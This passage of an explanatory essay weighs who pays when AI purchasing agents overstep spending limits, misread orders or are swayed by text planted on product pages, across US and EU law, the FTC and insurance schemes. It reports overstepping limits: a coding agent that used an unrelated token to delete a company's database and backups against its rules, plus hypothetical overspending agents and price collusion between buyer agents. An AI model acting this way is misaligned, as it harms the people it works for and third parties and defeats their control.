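| $620 overstep | Household, until it tells the issuer to stop the agent | Household, on the likelier readings of "person" | Household, but it can return the goods within 14 days | Whoever failed to send or check the limit |
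| $480 misreading | Household, unless the seller accepts a return | Household, unless the seller accepts a return | Household loses about $55 after a return | Usually the provider; the household if one short instruction would have prevented it |
| Planted text | Uncertain, because the household can argue fraud; the seller if it lied about the product | Probably the household; the seller if it lied about the product | Household loses the return postage; the seller may owe more if it wrote the text | The marketplace or the provider; the seller if it wrote the text |

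## When must the agent's maker or operator answer for it?

A human clerk who places a $620 order under a $500 limit may have to compensate the firm, or the seller under her warranty of authority, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites the law firm Gamma Law's analysis that American courts can't impose damages on software. A user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person has to bear the loss.

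*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) separates three roles. A developer builds the model or the product around it and chooses its default behavior. A deployer connects the agent to accounts and sets its transaction limits. A user makes the request. The small firm is both deployer and user, and its provider is a developer, though another company may have trained the model.

The firm usually has to pay the seller first and can then try to recover the money from the provider. Recovery is often difficult because the provider wrote the contract and the firm's loss is purely financial.

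### Contract terms

A provider can use its contract to disclaim liability, limit damages and make human oversight a condition of the service, according to the law firm FKKS. A business customer can instead ask for an indemnity that requires the provider to pay for harm from the agent's unauthorized actions. A supermarket chain might get one, but a small firm accepting the terms of a $20 subscription online will not.

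Software contracts often cap the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. At $20 a month, a cap of $240 would cover the $120 by which the $620 order exceeded the limit, or the $90 the firm overspent on substitute toner, but not a mistaken $5,400 copier lease. The cap matters only if the firm has a valid claim, and in many contracts the provider promises very little about the quality of an AI system's output.

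The firm's best contract claim is that the provider broke a specific promise. If the provider advertised a spending limit and its software didn't enforce it, the firm didn't get the product it paid for. The toner order broke no such promise. In the EU and Britain, consumers are in a better position than firms because courts can disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts.

### Negligence, and the rule for employers

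Liability for negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. FKKS expects courts to look at how companies chose a vendor, tested an agent, supervised it and responded to incidents. The Australian law firm Thomsons describes a similar test, under which an organization may be liable for foreseeable harm that better design, testing or supervision could have reduced.

An incident in April 2026 shows how several companies can share the blame. As Brinsa recounts, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit a problem with a credential, found a token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete PocketOS's main database and backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion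 and the cloud platform didn't require confirmation. PocketOS could have stored the token elsewhere, the cloud provider could have required confirmation, and the agent's makers could have built a product that followed its rules.

Under the economic loss rule, most American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties who have a contract. A firm that spends $90 too much on toner has a purely financial loss and a contract with the agent's provider, so it would find it harder to recover that loss through a negligence claim than the owner of a deleted database would.

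Courts could also borrow the rule for employers, who are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Forbidding the act isn't always a defense. A shop may have to pay for a crash its delivery driver caused by speeding, even though it told him not to speed. If courts applied this rule to software, a firm couldn't escape liability to outsiders just by showing that its agent broke a limit.

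That would help the outsiders but not the firm. To help the firm, a court would have to treat the provider as the employer, which is a poor comparison because the firm gives the agent its tasks and receives the goods. *Mobley v. Workday* comes closest to making a provider directly liable. FKKS reports that a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling is preliminary, and it concerns people the software rejected rather than Workday's own customers.

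An operator that has to answer to outsiders for its agent's actions may then make a claim against its AI provider. *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that, while looking for the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation, and then a separate dispute with its AI provider over who should have prevented the agreement.

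### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature passed as AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the small firm's agent harms an outsider, neither the firm nor its provider can use this defense.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition in California's AB 316 "narrow but targeted". According to the California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), no defendant was known to have succeeded with the prohibited defense, though Air Canada had tried it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final text expressly allows that evidence.

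A provider can therefore still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the text someone planted on a product page, or that the firm set its limit badly. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. A firm that has lost $90 still needs a legal basis for holding the provider liable for financial loss, and the economic loss rule applies.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is much stricter on makers. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and treats a company that supplies an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. An agent launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive unless the provider substantially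 modifies it. Giving the agent a major new model might count as a substantial modification.

Several of its rules would suit disputes about AI agents. A provider can't exclude or cap this liability by contract, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court should presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

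But the directive doesn't cover unwanted purchases. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Purely economic loss doesn't create liability, so a household gets nothing for the $620 order or the $480 toner. The directive also defines a defect by safety rather than fitness for use, and the wrong toner is useless but not dangerous.

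If an agent searching for a receipt deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them under the directive, unless it could restore them from a free backup. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under the directive even in Europe, because it is a company and its database was for professional use.

The directive leaves other national liability rules in place, so a European buyer who has lost only money has to rely on contract or on a national rule about fault, much as an American buyer does.

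### The Federal Trade Commission

On September 25, 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies this argument to businesses that use agents as well as those that make them.

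Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. But the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and nobody told the small firm's agent to buy a substitute. The comparison with a tool is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't settle which company to blame.

Five days after the speech, an FTC official announced an investigation of AI developers, which the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. On October 14 the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and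 privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC uses such subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they don't establish that anyone broke the law. Most of the incidents that prompted them involve hacking rather than shopping.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Ferguson's record suggests that deception is the more likely basis for a case in a dispute about purchases. In 2024 he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he didn't think a company was liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The same day, Brinsa notes, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. A provider that advertises a firm spending limit, knowing that its agent can exceed it, looks more like DoNotPay than Rytr.

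The household might not get its money back even if the case succeeds. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to win refunds for them.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress for stricter rules on developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for not doing enough to restrain their models' ability to hack, so it has little bearing on purchases such as toner. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Whether that would help a buyer depends on whether "harm" includes lost money.

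### How a stated limit changes the blame

In Australia too, according to Thomsons, a limit the seller never heard about doesn't affect what the firm owes. But a limit can change who is at fault between the firm and its provider.

A limit on the agent's permission can show that the operator was careful. A firm that capped orders at $500, listed the approved sellers and set both limits on the card itself has taken sensible precautions. A firm that typed the cap into a chat and then gave the agent a card with a $10,000 limit is in a worse position, because the message proves that it knew about the risk and still let the agent spend more. PocketOS had the same problem, because it had safety rules but left its agent able to use a token that let it break them.

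A spending limit can also make an overstep look like a product defect. Courts have no simple standard for judging whether an agent chose toner well, but they can tell that a $620 purchase exceeds a $500 limit. FKKS expects American courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible, and an agent can easily be built to compare the price with the limit before paying. Under the EU directive, courts consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent. A spending control is also meant to prevent damage, but the damage is financial, so the directive provides no compensation. The limit is therefore most useful in a contract claim.

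The provider may reply that the owner set the limit badly. Suppose the owner meant to type $500 but typed $5,000, and the agent placed the $620 order, as that setting allowed. If the screen suggested $5,000 by default, or didn't make clear whether the number was in dollars or cents, some of the fault is the provider's. Where a court can divide fault, it might assign 25 percent to the owner and reduce a $120 claim to $90.

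If providers are liable for broken limits but not for bad choices, they have a reason to offer few limits, or to call them "preferences" and promise nothing. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the lack of a basic spending control as a design defect too. FKKS expects plaintiffs to make a similar argument about agents that don't ask for approval before high-stakes actions.

### Whose side is the agent on?

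So far the provider has been at worst careless, but it may also profit from the bad purchase. Suppose the seller of the substitute toner pays the provider an 8 percent commission, or $38.40 on the $480 order, and the seller of the usual brand pays nothing.

Under section 8.02 of the Restatement of Agency, a human agent must not take a material benefit like this from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal consents. A court can order a disloyal agent to give up the commission even if the principal lost nothing. This remedy would suit the toner dispute because the firm could claim the $38.40 without proving it would otherwise have chosen the cheaper brand.

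It is uncertain whether a provider owes this duty today, and its terms will probably deny it. A statute could impose the duty on the company, which would avoid the question of whether software can be loyal. Investment advice offers a precedent. In 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that registered advisers who give advice through software owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers.

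The law professor Jack Balkin has argued for similar duties on online companies that hold people's data. His critics Lina Khan and David Pozen answered in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to users when its profits depend on exploiting them and its directors owe duties to shareholders. That objection applies strongly to a provider that earns its money from commissions, and less to one that charges subscriptions.

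A complete ban on commissions could also raise the price of agents, and some users would accept biased advice in return for a free service. A milder rule would require the provider to disclose the commission on each order and to rank products without regard to it. Consent hidden in the terms of service would mean little, because the owner couldn't tell which orders the commissions affected.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't help with honest mistakes. An agent that bought overnight delivery because it misjudged how much toner was left had no conflict of interest.

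### Setting money aside

Other proposals provide a fund before anything goes wrong.

| Fund | Where the money comes from | What it solves | Who may go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Premiums from the provider or the user | Spreads losses over many users | People with small losses or excluded claims |
| Bond | A guarantor, which then recovers from the provider | Covers a provider that can't or won't pay | Later claimants, once the bond runs out |
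| Capped account (peculium) | The agent's owner | Limits the owner's risk and shows sellers what they can claim | Sellers whose claims exceed the account; the owner |
| A-corp | A company's own assets | Gives victims someone to sue | Anyone whose loss exceeds those assets |

Insurance is the most familiar option. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover claims against companies whose AI tools underperform. But liability insurance pays only when the provider is legally liable, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the economic loss rule. To recover its $90, the firm would need either a law making the provider liable or a policy covering its own losses. If that policy had a $500 deductible, it would pay nothing for a $90 loss.

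Insurers also worry that many losses could happen at once. A faulty update that made a million agents overspend by $90 each would cost $90 million in a day. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance-data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

A bond is a guarantor's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the provider doesn't meet its obligations. Many American states already require bonds from building contractors. If a provider with a $50,000 bond went bankrupt owing $90 to each of 1,000 users, each user would get $50.

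Roman law had a model for the capped account. Enslaved people in Rome couldn't own property, but a slaveholder could let one of them manage a fund called a peculium. People who traded with the enslaved person could sue the slaveholder, usually for no more than the fund held plus whatever he had gained from the deal. If he had put that person in charge of a shop, he was liable for all its business, though he could limit the manager's authority by posting a clear notice outside. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital version of the peculium for robots.

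The small firm could put $2,000 in such an account and owe sellers nothing beyond that. If a malfunction sent a $620 order to each of four sellers, they would claim $2,480 in total, and $480 would go unpaid. Under current law the firm would probably owe the full amount, so the account would protect the firm at the sellers' expense. Sellers might respond by checking the balance before shipping. The account wouldn't compensate the firm for bad purchases, because the money in it is the firm's own.

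The proposal by Arbel and colleagues goes furthest. It would create the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, an AI-run company that could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Identifiable people would have to own it and could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and its AI manager could give other AI systems narrower permissions. If an A-corp sold purchasing services to the small firm, it could owe the firm the $120 excess or compensate a seller, much as a human clerk would.

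Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to behave better because it has something to lose. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so damages would make its goal harder to reach. A-corps that managed their affairs badly would run out of resources and disappear. This responds to Kolt's doubt that penalties can deter software, but it assumes that AI systems have lasting goals and plan ahead. An agent that stops running once it has ordered the toner may have no such goal.

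Creditors can lose money when badly run A-corps disappear. If an A-corp failed with $300 in its account, a seller with a $620 claim would lose at least $320 unless the A-corp's owners were also liable. Owners could keep taking the profits out and leave little for victims, as some owners of ordinary companies do. A minimum balance or compulsory insurance would reduce the shortfall but make each A-corp more expensive to run, which is hard to justify for an agent that buys $40 boxes of pens.
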